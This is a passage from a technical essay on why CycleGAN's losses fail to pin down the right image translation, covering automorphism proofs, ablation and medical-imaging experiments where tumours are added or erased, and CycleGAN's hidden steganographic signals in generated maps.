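is also perfect. The proof checks each term of the loss:

- Reshuffling $X$ leaves its distribution unchanged, so $G$ still turns it into the distribution of $Y$.
- $F$ turns $Y$ into the distribution of $X$, and undoing the shuffle leaves that distribution unchanged too.
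- The round trip from $X$ gives $\varphi^{-1}(F(G(\varphi(x))))$. Since $F$ undoes $G$, this is $\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x))=x$. The round trip from $Y$ works the same way.

The new solution is different unless $\varphi$ leaves practically every image unchanged. If $G(\varphi(x))$ equalled $G(x)$ for practically every image $x$, applying $F$ to both sides would give $\varphi(x)=x$ for practically every image.

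The second result is the converse. Given any two perfect solutions $(G,F)$ and $(G',F')$, exactly one automorphism turns the first into the second. It translates an image with $G'$ and brings it back with $F$, so $\varphi(x)=F(G'(x))$. Both maps match distributions and are invertible, so $\varphi$ is an automorphism. Applying $G$ to $\varphi(x)$ gives $G(F(G'(x)))=G'(x)$, as required. In the two-camera example, $\varphi(x)=(3-x)-3=-x$, which is the same reflection as before.

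Together these results give a complete list of the perfect solutions, one for each automorphism of $X$. These solutions form a principal homogeneous space, the structure in the paper's title, which means that exactly one symmetry takes any given solution to any other. The loss does not distinguish the content-preserving map, which the designers want, from the other perfect solutions. Nobody can therefore detect a wrong pairing by computing the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses on new unpaired images, however many they collect.

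The theorems assume that perfect solutions exist, and they are most worrying for designers when the content-preserving map is one of them, which it often isn't. Suppose 30% of the dogs in the training photographs are black and 70% of the cats are. A translation that keeps every animal's coat colour produces too few black cats, and an ideal discriminator penalises it. Other translations match the distributions perfectly by turning some pale dogs into black cats, so the loss is misspecified, not merely underspecified. Wang and Lin's generator, which learned to turn yellow grass green, was trained on two sets of photographs that differed in a similar way.

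### How common automorphisms are

This matters because real collections of images nearly always have automorphisms other than the one that leaves every image unchanged, as Moriakov and colleagues show. A distribution has such automorphisms if it has a continuous part, or if two separate images have exactly the same probability and so can swap places. A domain of ten equally likely images would have 3,628,800 automorphisms, one for each way of ordering them.

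The continuous part has the same structure as an interval $[0,c]$ with uniform probability, and the proof reverses this interval by sending $x$ to $c-x$. For a single number such as brightness, this swaps the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on, even if the distribution is not symmetric.

For images, a reshuffling built this way may be discontinuous, sending nearly identical images to completely different ones. Moriakov and colleagues concede that a neural network might not be able to learn such a map, so they also prove a result about smooth maps.

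Suppose a smooth, reversible function $f$ generates the images from a list of $n$ independent standard normal numbers, which act as a code for each picture. Rotating the space of codes leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged. So the following steps give a smooth automorphism of the images:

1. Convert the picture to its code, $f^{-1}(x)$.
2. Rotate the code with a rotation $T$.
3. Turn the rotated code back into a picture, $f(T(f^{-1}(x)))$.

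Generative models that run in both directions, such as Glow, have this form. Moriakov and colleagues take Glow's success as a sign that the assumption holds for natural images, but it shows only that such a model can approximate the distribution of photographs. The practical worry doesn't depend on the assumption being exactly true, because an approximate automorphism would still give a wrong translation with a nearly perfect loss.

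de Bézenac and colleagues use the rotation argument to build their infinite family of solutions, by converting one domain to a normal distribution, rotating by any angle $\theta$ and converting the result to the other domain. Because the angle can change gradually, a continuous path of perfect solutions leads from the right translation to badly wrong ones. The adversarial and cycle-consistency losses are flat along this path, so neither would correct a generator that drifted along it.

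Shrestha and Fu later proved, under weaker conditions, that a continuous reshuffling exists whenever the density is continuous and positive everywhere on a domain that is, roughly, in one piece without holes. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, start from the same reflection of a normal distribution and prove that one matched pair of samples can make the answer unique, given an extra condition on how the true map depends on its inputs.

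### A bound for the loss with an identity term

Adding an identity loss breaks the exact ties. Moriakov and colleagues ask how much worse a reshuffled solution can then be, and prove that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G\circ\varphi,\ \varphi^{-1}\circ F)\ \le\ \max(C_\varphi,1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G,F)\;+\;2\,\alpha_{\text{id}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\|\varphi(x)-x\|.$$

The left side is the loss of the reshuffled pair, where $G\circ\varphi$ means applying $\varphi$ first and then $G$. On the right, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G,F)$ is the loss of the original pair, which need not be perfect. Both losses include the identity term, weighted by $\alpha_{\text{id}}$. $\mathbb{E}_{x}\|\varphi(x)-x\|$ is the average distance the reshuffling moves an image. Undoing the reshuffling increases the distance between two images by at most a factor of $C_\varphi$. For a left-right flip, $C_\varphi$ is 1 because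 the flip only rearranges pixels.

The proof again goes term by term. The adversarial terms don't change. The reconstruction error can grow, because $\varphi^{-1}$ acts on an imperfect reconstruction and may stretch its error by a factor of up to $C_\varphi$. Each of the two identity errors can grow by the distance the shuffle moves an image, which gives the factor 2. $\varphi^{-1}$ can also stretch the identity error of the generator that translates into $X$, because it acts on that generator's output.

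In the camera example, $C_\varphi$ is 1 and the reflection moves a reading by $2|x|$, or about 1.6 on average. The right map has a loss of $6\alpha_{\text{id}}$, so the reversed map's loss is at most $6\alpha_{\text{id}}+3.2\alpha_{\text{id}}=9.2\alpha_{\text{id}}$. Its actual loss is $6.2\alpha_{\text{id}}$, only $0.2\alpha_{\text{id}}$ more than the right map's, so the bound is correct but loose.

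Anyone applying the result should know that the paper's notation is inconsistent. It introduces $G$ as the map from $X$ to $Y$, but its formula for the loss compares the output of $F$ on $X$ with $Y$, as though the roles were exchanged. The second theorem also exchanges them. (The account above keeps $G$ as the map from $X$ to $Y$ throughout.) In most places this is harmless. In the identity term, which the paper writes as

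$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\|F(y)-y\| + \mathbb{E}_{x}\|G(x)-x\|,$$

it changes the meaning. If $F$ maps $X$ to $Y$, the formula is the identity loss of 2017. But in the proof of the bound, $G$ maps $X$ to $Y$. The term $\|G(x)-x\|$ then penalises $G$ for changing a horse, which is its job. Zhu and colleagues describe this penalty as part of SimGAN, an earlier method that they compared with CycleGAN.

The proof depends on this reading because it averages over images from $X$, and reshuffling $X$ leaves such an average unchanged. The published 2017 loss averages $\|G(y)-y\|$ over images from $Y$, whose distribution $\varphi$ need not preserve, so the same step fails. Moriakov and colleagues have therefore not proved the bound for that loss. The two versions happen to give the same numbers in the example with two cameras, but they can differ a great deal for horses and zebras, because the 2017 loss can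 be zero for a perfect translator and the version in the proof can't.

Moriakov and colleagues draw on the bound to advise against using CycleGAN between very different domains in critical tasks such as medical imaging. When two domains differ greatly, as two types of medical scan do, designers have to give the identity term a small weight or the generators will barely translate. The researchers also expect a good translator's identity loss to be much larger than the loss that many reshufflings add, so wrong solutions would score almost as well as right ones. That expectation is a plausible guess, not part of the proof. Still, the camera example supports the advice for the 2017 loss as well, because the gap between the right and reversed maps had almost vanished when the means were 6 apart.

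### The argument from simplicity

If so many wrong solutions achieve a perfect loss, CycleGAN should fail far more often than it does. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) addressed this puzzle in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, a few months after CycleGAN appeared. Their example is a network that turns handbags into shoes of a similar style. It could swap stripes and checks, much as coat colours were swapped in the dog and cat example, and might still meet both the adversarial and the cycle-consistency requirements. They conclude, as Moriakov and colleagues later did, that cycle consistency can't explain why this doesn't usually happen.

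One hypothesis is that the right translation is the simplest map that produces the target distribution. A map's complexity here is the smallest number of layers in a network that can compute it. A map that scrambles the pairing between inputs and outputs should need more layers, because it has to both translate and scramble. On this hypothesis, researchers succeed because they choose networks just deep enough to match the target domain and too shallow to scramble the pairing.

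Their own example shows how far this can go, using a horizontal line segment in the plane as one domain and the same segment moved upwards as the other. Infinitely many maps take the first to the second while preserving the uniform distribution. A network with a single hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them: the one that moves each point straight up, and the one that also reverses the segment, sending $x$ to $1-x$. Restricting the network to simple maps therefore rules out every wrong answer except the reversal. This is the same error as the second map in the camera example, where $x+3$ and $3-x$ are also equally simple. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and compare it to cars that came out in mirror-image poses in DiscoGAN, a method similar to CycleGAN.

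They tested the idea on DiscoGAN by varying its depth from 4 to 14 layers on photographs of faces. If they are right, adding layers beyond the necessary number should make the pairing worse even when the outputs still look right. In the results below, mismatch measures how much the outputs differ from real images of the target domain, so lower is better. Similarity compares the features that a face-recognition network extracts from the input and the output, so higher means a closer likeness to the original person.

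| Layers | Male to female: mismatch | Male to female: similarity | Removing glasses: mismatch | Removing glasses: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 | 0.323 | 0.470 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 | 0.159 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.071 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 14 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.081 | 0.146 |

The similarity score drops sharply at 8 layers in one task and at 10 in the other, and adding more layers after that hardly improves the match with the target domain, as the hypothesis predicts. One weakness of the score is that it is highest for the 4-layer networks, which translate worst and so change the images least. Deeper networks of this design might also lose facial detail, which would lower the score without changing the pairing.

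In a second test, Galanti and colleagues dropped the cycle-consistency loss and trained with the adversarial loss alone. The outputs remained closely related to the inputs when the networks changed hair colour, gender or glasses, and when they turned outlines into shoes. With handbags and shoes, the networks produced no meaningful translation. So a modest network can keep the pairing without a cycle-consistency loss on some tasks.

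### What the simplicity argument assumes

Galanti and colleagues also prove that the number of simplest maps between two domains is at most the number of automorphisms that a network of up to twice the minimal depth can compute. The doubling makes sense because the construction $\varphi(x)=F(G'(x))$ goes out through one network and back through another. The theorem is useful only if such shallow automorphisms are rare, which Galanti and colleagues predict but do not prove. The theorem also assumes that a network's behaviour essentially determines its weights. They prove this for networks with one hidden layer and describe the general question as open.

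Galanti and colleagues looked for shallow automorphisms by training DiscoGAN to translate a domain into itself, with a reward for changing the image, at depths from 2 to 12 layers. The shallow networks copied the image despite the reward. Deeper ones copied it but changed the background colour, and the deepest produced other maps that did not recover the original image on the round trip. Galanti and colleagues count this as finding no automorphism. However, a failed search is weak evidence that none exist, and a reversible change of background colour is close to the tint shifts that led Zhu and colleagues to add an identity loss. Moriakov and colleagues later ran a similar search with CycleGAN on handwritten digits and found a reshuffling.

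The DiscoGAN results don't carry over directly to CycleGAN, which Galanti and colleagues left for future work. They thought its patch discriminators might hide the effect of extra layers. CycleGAN's nine residual blocks alone contain about 18 layers, more than the deepest DiscoGAN they tried. If depth were the deciding factor, CycleGAN should routinely scramble faces, horses and street maps. A residual network that starts out close to copying its input may behave like a much shallower one, but then part of what the hypothesis explains by depth is due to the starting point.

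The experiments by de Bézenac and colleagues support the same conclusion. With larger starting weights, the model no longer learned the correct matching, although the training task was the same, so a limit on the number of layers can't explain why it learned the matching with smaller ones. They argue that complexity alone can't account for what a task means. Their digit-swapping task supports this, because it has two reasonable translations and the designers could want either, but the simplest map can be at most one of them.

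*Guiding the One-to-one Mapping in CycleGAN via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reports that in some circumstances CycleGAN learns a map that is "just a random one" among the many that satisfy its loss. If training consistently led to the simplest map, the result would not be random. The network probably does narrow the choice, as the simplicity argument holds, and the depth experiments are evidence for this. But the argument looks less convincing as a full explanation, and it doesn't show that the simplest map is the one designers want.

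### Which solution a network finds

The theorems describe the set of maps with the best possible loss. As Shrestha and Fu point out, whether this set has one member or many depends on the loss, not the optimisation procedure. Even if infinitely many of these maps are wrong, training may still reach the right one almost every time, because the starting weights lie near it or because the network can't easily represent the others. Training can also stall before reaching the best solution, even when there is only one.

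The exact theorems also don't cover imperfect solutions, the only kind real generators reach. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture, not the loss, is a major reason CycleGAN doesn't scramble its inputs more often. Finding out which translation a given network learns requires training it on a task where the right pairing is already known.

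## Experiments that change the loss or the training data

Cityscapes is a collection of street photographs, each paired with a label map that marks every pixel as road, car, building, tree or another category. Experimenters can use these pairs to check which translation CycleGAN has learned. Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on 2,975 Cityscapes images, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. They withheld the pairing during training and used it only to score the results.

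### Removing terms from the loss

Zhu and colleagues trained versions of CycleGAN with parts of the loss removed and compared them with pix2pix, which learns from paired images. Every version used the same network design. They scored the label maps by the share of pixels labeled correctly. They scored the photographs by having a recognition network label each one and comparing its labels with the original map.

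| Training method | Labels to photographs | Photographs to labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle-consistency loss alone | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial loss alone | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial loss and forward cycle | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial loss and backward cycle | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Full loss (adversarial and both cycles) | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| pix2pix, with pairs | 0.71 | 0.85 |

A label map can score quite well without depending on the photograph. With the adversarial loss alone, the generator produced the same label map for every photograph and still got 53% of the pixels right, because street scenes tend to share a layout. With the full loss, it got 58% right, only 5 points more.

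Per-class accuracy separates the methods better because it gives every category equal weight, however few pixels it covers. On this measure, the adversarial loss alone scored 0.11, the full loss 0.22 and pix2pix 0.40. The cycle-consistency loss therefore made the label maps match the photographs more closely, but it closed only a little over a third of the gap to pix2pix. Since pix2pix used the same generator design, the networks were capable of a much better translation than CycleGAN's training produced.

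The forward cycle turns a label map into a photograph and back, and the backward cycle turns a photograph into a label map and back. Using only one of them often made training unstable and caused mode collapse, especially in the direction whose cycle was removed. With the forward cycle alone, the generator that turns photographs into label maps again produced the same label map for every photograph. The forward cycle applies this generator only to generated photographs, so it does not constrain the generator's output for real ones. The backward cycle alone did even worse, producing outputs that did not look like label maps at all.

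For turning labels into photographs, however, the forward cycle scored 0.55 and the full loss 0.52. Per-class accuracy was also slightly higher with the forward cycle, at 0.18 against 0.17. Zhu and colleagues give one figure for each version and no spread across repeated runs, so these differences are too small to show that the second cycle does harm, but it gave no visible help on this task. The adversarial loss alone scored 0.51, so the evidence that the cycle-consistency loss is essential comes mostly from the per-class scores and from turning photographs into labels.

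Zhu and colleagues also tried SimGAN, which penalises the generator for every pixel it changes. It scored 0.20 from labels to photographs and 0.47 from photographs to labels, and the latter is worse than giving every photograph the same label map. A label map and a photograph of the same street have very different colours, so a penalty on changed pixels discourages the correct output.

Unpaired training did much better when people judged only whether the images looked real. In a test with aerial photographs and street maps, participants tried to pick the real image from a pair containing one real and one generated image. At 512 by 512 pixels, CycleGAN's aerial photographs fooled them in 37.5% of trials and pix2pix's in 33.9%. CycleGAN's maps fooled them in 16.5% of trials and pix2pix's in 8.5%. The comparison with Cityscapes is loose because the tasks differ, but the better result is expected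 from a loss that rewards realism directly.

### Sunsets, trees and buildings

The evidence that the identity loss keeps CycleGAN from turning Monet's daytime scenes into sunsets is a side-by-side comparison of photographs generated from a few training-set paintings, with and without the loss. The photographs made with it kept the paintings' colours more closely. Zhu and colleagues did not count how many daytime scenes became sunsets in either version, so the comparison shows that the identity loss can correct the colours, but not how reliably.

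CycleGAN's designers blame the loss for turning daytime paintings into sunsets, but the training data may also have contributed. They trained on 1,074 Monets and 6,853 landscape photographs from Flickr. If sunsets are more common among the photographs than among the paintings, the adversarial loss would reward turning some daytime paintings into sunsets. Nobody reports how common sunsets are in either set, so this remains a guess.

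On Cityscapes, CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. This resembles the automorphisms in the proofs, because the other generator can undo a consistent swap and restore the photograph. The identity loss does little to prevent the swap, because the generator can return label maps unchanged and still label trees as buildings when it translates a photograph.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that resolving the ambiguity may require weak semantic supervision, meaning at least a little information about what the images show. They think the gap between paired and unpaired training may in some cases be impossible to close without it. This concedes more than their remarks about dogs and cats, since a better network would not resolve which label means "tree".

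### Digits that should have been copied

Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as both domains. Copying the input was therefore the right answer, and generators that did this would have had a perfect loss. The researchers trained a separate network to recognise digits and used it to compare each output with its input.

The generators tended to replace each digit with a particular other digit instead of copying it. The replacements often formed short cycles, such as turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. Moriakov and colleagues suggest that the networks separated a digit's identity from its handwriting style, then shuffled the identities. Since MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit, a consistent shuffle is close to an automorphism and can add almost nothing to the loss.

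Here the shape changed when the designers wanted it preserved, which is almost the reverse of the dog-to-cat failure, where they wanted a change of shape and got almost none. The adversarial and cycle-consistency losses therefore don't automatically preserve the input.

The generator in this experiment was unusual because it passed every image through a bottleneck, a fully connected layer in the middle of the network, and had no skip connections from the early layers to the late ones. Skip connections carry fine detail past the middle of a network, which makes copying easier. Without them, the generator had to redraw each digit from what the bottleneck retained, so drawing a 6 from the bottleneck's code for a 2 may be no harder than drawing the 2 again.

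The missing skip connections can't be the whole explanation, though, because CycleGAN's usual generator doesn't have them either. It shrinks a 256 by 256 image to a 64 by 64 grid but stores 256 numbers at each point. That makes 1,048,576 numbers, over five times the 196,608 in the original image, so it has plenty of room to pass the image through unchanged. Its residual blocks also make copying easy, but the digit generator had those too, so its bottleneck seems the more likely cause.

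Moriakov and colleagues did not train a second digit generator without the bottleneck to test this. Their result shows that CycleGAN can learn a wrong pairing in practice, which the proofs alone could not show, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary generators and photographs.

An identity loss would probably have prevented the shuffling. When both domains are the same, it penalises any departure from copying, so shuffling would no longer achieve as low a loss as copying. Moriakov and colleagues presumably left it out, because they use "CycleGAN loss" for the version without that term and describe the digit experiment as a test of CycleGAN.

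### Mirrored brain scans

Moriakov and colleagues then tested whether the loss could detect a specific error. They used brain scans from BRATS2015, a collection with matching images in two types of magnetic resonance imaging, T1 and FLAIR, which make different tissues look bright. They trained four models to translate between the types, with identity weights of 0, 10, 20 and 40. These generators did have skip connections.

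After training, they flipped the generated scans from left to right and recalculated the loss. A brain is nearly symmetrical, so a mirrored scan looks real, but any tumour is on the wrong side. They measured fidelity by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the output with the true scan pixel by pixel. A fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

| Identity weight | Loss | Loss when mirrored | T1 to FLAIR | T1 to FLAIR, mirrored | FLAIR to T1 | FLAIR to T1, mirrored |
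|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 | 27.1 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 15.8 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, mirroring raised the loss by only 22%, from 0.83 to 1.01. Fidelity from T1 to FLAIR fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, about a sevenfold increase in squared error, and the squared error from FLAIR to T1 rose more than elevenfold. The loss therefore penalized only slightly an error that could put a tumour in the wrong half of the brain.

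With an identity weight of 10, mirroring multiplied the loss by five, so mirrored scans now scored worse than correct ones. Yet the fidelity of the ordinary, unmirrored outputs improved by less than 1 decibel, and raising the weight further did not improve it consistently. This is probably because these generators were not already mirroring their outputs. Skip connections pass each part of the image on in its original position, which would make a flip hard to learn.

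The researchers made the mirrored solution by hand, so the experiment tests the loss, not what training finds. The experiment also overstates how much protection the identity loss gives, because they mirrored every generator output, including those for scans already in the target domain. A generator that mirrored T1 scans but left FLAIR scans unchanged could still have a low identity loss under the 2017 definition.

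### Changing the share of tumours

The experiments so far changed the loss or the network. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) kept each loss fixed and changed the training images. They used simulated brain scans from an earlier BRATS collection and translated FLAIR into T1. They had 1,700 image slices, half with tumours. They set aside 300 for testing and built the training sets from the rest.

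Cohen and colleagues trained 11 CycleGANs on FLAIR and T1 images. Half the FLAIR training images showed tumours in every case, but the share of T1 training images with tumours varied from 0% to 100% across the models, in steps of 10 percentage points. All the models were then given the same test scans. If the translation preserved the medical content, the share of outputs with tumours would not depend on the share in the T1 training images.

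The more tumours the T1 training images contained, the more often a classifier found tumours in the translated test scans. The model trained with no tumours in its target domain removed them from scans of sick patients, while the one trained with only images with tumours in that domain added them to healthy brains, and some of the additions were hard to spot.

The classifier, used in place of a doctor, was right on only 80% of the test images, so its result for any single scan is unreliable. But the same classifier was applied to every model's outputs, and a fixed error rate would not by itself produce a steady rise. The translated scans show the same trend, with tumours gradually appearing and growing as their share in the training data increases. Tumours also shrank or grew in some scans that the classifier labelled correctly for every model, so counting diagnoses misses some of the damage.

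A short calculation shows why the loss would favour this. Suppose a generator translates perfectly and keeps every tumour, so half its outputs show one, while a share $t$ of the real T1 images do. Against an ideal discriminator, its least-squares adversarial loss is

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{0.5}{0.5+t}\right)^2+\tfrac12\left(\frac{0.5}{1.5-t}\right)^2.$$

The adversarial loss is at its minimum, 0.25, when $t$ is one half. It rises to 0.56 when $t$ is zero, so a generator can lower this loss by about 0.31 by erasing every tumour. Erasing tumours also makes the original scans harder to restore. If a tumour covers 5% of a slice and the restored pixels there are wrong by 0.5 on average, the cycle-consistency loss rises by $10 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, where the first 0.5 is the share of scans with tumours. This increase is smaller than the drop in adversarial loss, so the total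 loss is still lower when the generator erases tumours.

With the same invented figures, a milder mismatch gives a different result. If 30% of the T1 images show tumours, a generator would have to erase two in five tumours to match that rate. This would lower the adversarial loss by only 0.03 and raise the round-trip loss by 0.05. The generator is more likely to erase small tumours than large ones, because small ones contribute fewer pixels to the reconstruction error.

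Cohen and colleagues compared CycleGAN with two methods that learn from paired scans. One used a discriminator that also receives the input, as in pix2pix, and the other used only the pixel difference from the true scan as its loss. CycleGAN changed the diagnosis most and the pixel-loss method changed it least. The pixel-loss method failed badly only when its training data had no tumours. It could translate healthy scans after training only on scans with tumours, probably because those scans also contain plenty of healthy tissue.

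The comparison is not entirely fair, because only CycleGAN was trained on domains with different shares of tumours. Paired training requires the shares to be equal. The trend across the 11 CycleGAN models is therefore better evidence than the ranking of the three methods. Cohen and colleagues conclude that doctors should not interpret such translated images directly without a way to verify them, but they don't object to using the images as extra training data for other models.

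Some researchers want a network that adds and removes disease. *Mammo-GAN-Assisted Deep Network Training Scheme for Lesion Detection* uses normal patches of breast X-rays as one domain and patches with lesions as the other, so one generator simulates lesions and the other removes them. The system uses all three of CycleGAN's losses, including the identity loss, which doesn't directly penalise adding or removing a lesion. The loss doesn't distinguish this use from a hospital's conversion of FLAIR scans to T1, where the same change to a patient's scan would be a dangerous error.

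### Invented features in later medical work

Recent studies of invented features concentrate on virtual staining. Pathologists normally dye thin slices of tissue before examining them under a microscope. Virtual staining uses a network to predict what the dyed slice would look like, which saves time and leaves the tissue intact. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination as an output that diverges from the true stained image. Some hallucinations are obviously unrealistic, but the worse ones look like real tissue even though they match no patient's tissue.

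Oh and colleagues list underspecification among the causes, and say it is worse when training is unpaired. To demonstrate this, they replaced Pix2PixHD, a paired method, with CycleGAN, and found that the outputs became less similar to the true stain. But the swap changed the loss, the use of pairs and the network at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the decline.

Paired training doesn't remove the problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, trained staining models on matched images of kidney tissue. They showed three board-certified pathologists images from fully trained models and from poor models whose training had been stopped early, without the true stain for comparison. The pathologists reached a consensus on 127 images, 66 from the fully trained models and 61 from the poor ones.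 They gave good marks to many of the poor models' images, including some with realistic but invented features.

Having the true stain doesn't always help either. Huang and colleagues found that the values of common pixel measures, including the peak signal-to-noise ratio, overlapped too much between the two groups of images for a simple threshold to separate them. Their detector translates each image back and forth five times and examines the sequence. It correctly classified 99.8% of about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% of about 2,400 lung images.

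These figures measure something narrower than the detection of invented features, because the test grouped images by the model that produced them. Oh and colleagues object to this kind of test, arguing that well-trained models hallucinate too. Unlike in the tumour experiment, Huang and colleagues produced their poor images by stopping training early, so those images are evidence about incomplete training, not about a loss that rewards the wrong output.

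The usual scores for realism can be misleading. *Digital Staining with Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that the Fréchet inception distance does not measure whether structures are preserved. *Breast cancer classification in point-of-care ultrasound imaging* gives an example with two versions of CycleGAN that make standard ultrasound images look like those from a portable scanner. The untranslated images had a distance of 80.1 from real portable scans, and the two versions reduced it to 43.5 and 52.7. The version with the better score darkened parts of the image much more often, which could hide important information.

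A more useful evaluation breaks the errors down by what the tissue contains. *UNIStainNet* (2026), a newer method that predicts four different stains from one standard stain, reports failures on fewer than 3% of images of invasive carcinoma. Most of its remaining errors occurred in tissue without tumours, a difference that an average over all images would have hidden. Such a breakdown requires true stained images, and *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to identify every invented feature without a reference image. In clinical use there usually won't be one, because the translation is meant to avoid the need for it.

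There is still little evidence specific to CycleGAN. *GAN-Based Cross-Modality Brain MRI Synthesis* lists whether tumour shape is preserved among the questions that earlier CycleGAN studies had not explored enough. The experiment by Cohen and colleagues remains unusual in varying the share of disease in the training data and measuring the effect.

### Why the dogs stayed dogs

Zhu and colleagues report the dog-to-cat failure in a few sentences and a picture, and say their attempts at other changes of shape also had little success. They don't give measurements, describe the dog and cat photographs or say how many runs they did. The identity loss was probably off, so the case shows at most that the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses failed to produce a cat, and it isn't evidence of what all three losses do together.

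CycleGAN's designers tentatively suggested that the design of the generators was to blame for its failure to change shapes, and the digit experiment gives this some support. A generator with a different design turned 2s into 6s under the same two kinds of loss, so the cycle-consistency loss doesn't by itself prevent changes of shape. But a network can restore a digit almost exactly, because a digit is a few strokes on a plain background. The fur, whiskers and background garden in a photo of a dog are much harder to restore.

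The starting weights may have mattered as well. In de Bézenac and colleagues' experiments with points, networks with large starting weights moved the points a long way before any training. Zhu and colleagues used small starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so their generators probably began with a bias toward small changes.

The case for blaming the loss rests mainly on the break-even calculation, in which ordinary reconstruction errors are enough to give copying a lower loss than translating. Cityscapes adds some indirect support, because the same generators did far better there when trained on paired images. However, a street and its label map have the same outlines, so that result doesn't show that the generators could have changed a dog's shape.

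The training data can't be ruled out as a cause either. Zhu and colleagues attribute another failure, on a photograph of a person riding a horse, to a training set with no riders in it. There is no comparable clue for dogs and cats. If the dog and cat photographs had similar backgrounds and close-ups of fur, many patches could have passed for either animal, and the loss would have penalized copying less than usual.

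The effects of the loss and the architecture are hard to separate here, because whether the loss favours copying depends on how accurately the generators can restore a dog. Both most likely contributed, with generators that had difficulty reshaping and a loss that heavily penalised imprecise reshaping.

Two further runs would help to settle the question. The first would keep the generators and lower the cycle weight. If recognisable cats appeared, the generators were capable of producing them and the original loss had prevented it. The second would keep the loss and use a generator that can move parts of an image more easily. If that generator also returned the dogs almost unchanged, the architecture would be a much less convincing explanation. In both runs, comparing the loss of an exact copy with the loss of the trained generators would show whether training had reached a lower-loss solution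 or got stuck at a higher-loss one.

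## Experiments on information hidden in translated images

A generator that seems to drop a detail from a picture may still store it there in a form people don't notice. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), when they trained CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed plain grey there, yet the dots reappeared in the same places when the second generator turned the map back into a photograph.

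Steganography means hiding one message inside another. CycleGAN had not seen this photograph during training, so the second generator could not have memorised the roof and must have got the positions of the dots from the map. Chu and colleagues observed the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other kinds of images.

### Many photographs for each map

A street map leaves out the colours of roofs and the positions of trees, so many different photographs share one correct map. Here $G$ turns photographs into maps and $F$ turns maps into photographs (Chu and colleagues use the letters the other way round). If two different photographs have the same map $y$, then $F(y)$ can match at most one of them, but the cycle-consistency loss penalises a mismatch with either.

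Chu and colleagues describe the mismatch in terms of entropy, the average amount of information needed to specify an image from a domain. When one domain has much more entropy than the other, a one-to-one translation may be impossible. Translating a map into a photograph is easier, because a photograph can hold all the information in a map.

Suppose a map contains no hidden information about its photograph, and a fifth of the photograph's pixel values can't be inferred from the map. If each of those values is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, any guess between the two is wrong by 0.5 on average. The average error over the whole photograph is then $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and multiplying by the usual cycle weight of 10 gives a loss of 1.

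Faint extra variation in the map's grey areas can avoid most of that loss, much as faint colour in a line drawing would help restore the coloured boot. The adversarial loss stays low as long as the discriminator doesn't detect the variation. On these figures, the loss is misspecified because a map without the variation scores worse.

### Noise, compression and added trees

Chu and colleagues trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 passes, more than twice as many as Zhu and colleagues used. They first looked for the signal directly by exaggerating local contrast in the images. Areas of the generated map that had seemed solid contained a lot of fine texture. A real map processed the same way did not show this extra signal.

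They then added random noise $z$ to generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\|F(G(x)+z)-F(G(x))\|_1\big].$$

$V$ came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 grey levels out of 256. People can't see noise that weak, so $F$'s output should have changed very little if $F$ had relied on the streets and buildings visible in the map.

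By contrast, when the noise was smooth, so that neighbouring pixels received similar noise (a spatial correlation of 2 or more), $V$ quickly fell to near its minimum. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint variation from pixel to pixel rather than in the broad shapes that people read as the map.

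$V$ measures change rather than accuracy, so it could also be high for a network that is merely fragile. Fragility can't be the full explanation, though, because a fragile network with no hidden information couldn't have put the dots back on the roof.

Chu and colleagues also studied how the signal represents a particular object. They took a photograph of a grass field and edited a tree into it, then made a second version with the tree somewhere else. Subtracting the original map from each new map gave two faint patterns, $\Delta'$ and $\Delta''$. When they added both patterns to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees and no unexpected flaws. They explain this with the approximation

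$$F(G(x)+\Delta'+\Delta'') \approx F(G(x)) + dF\,\Delta' + dF\,\Delta'',$$

where $dF$ describes how $F$ responds to very small changes in its input. The patterns are weak enough for their effects to add up almost independently. Scaling a pattern up or down also scaled its effect in nearly the same proportion.

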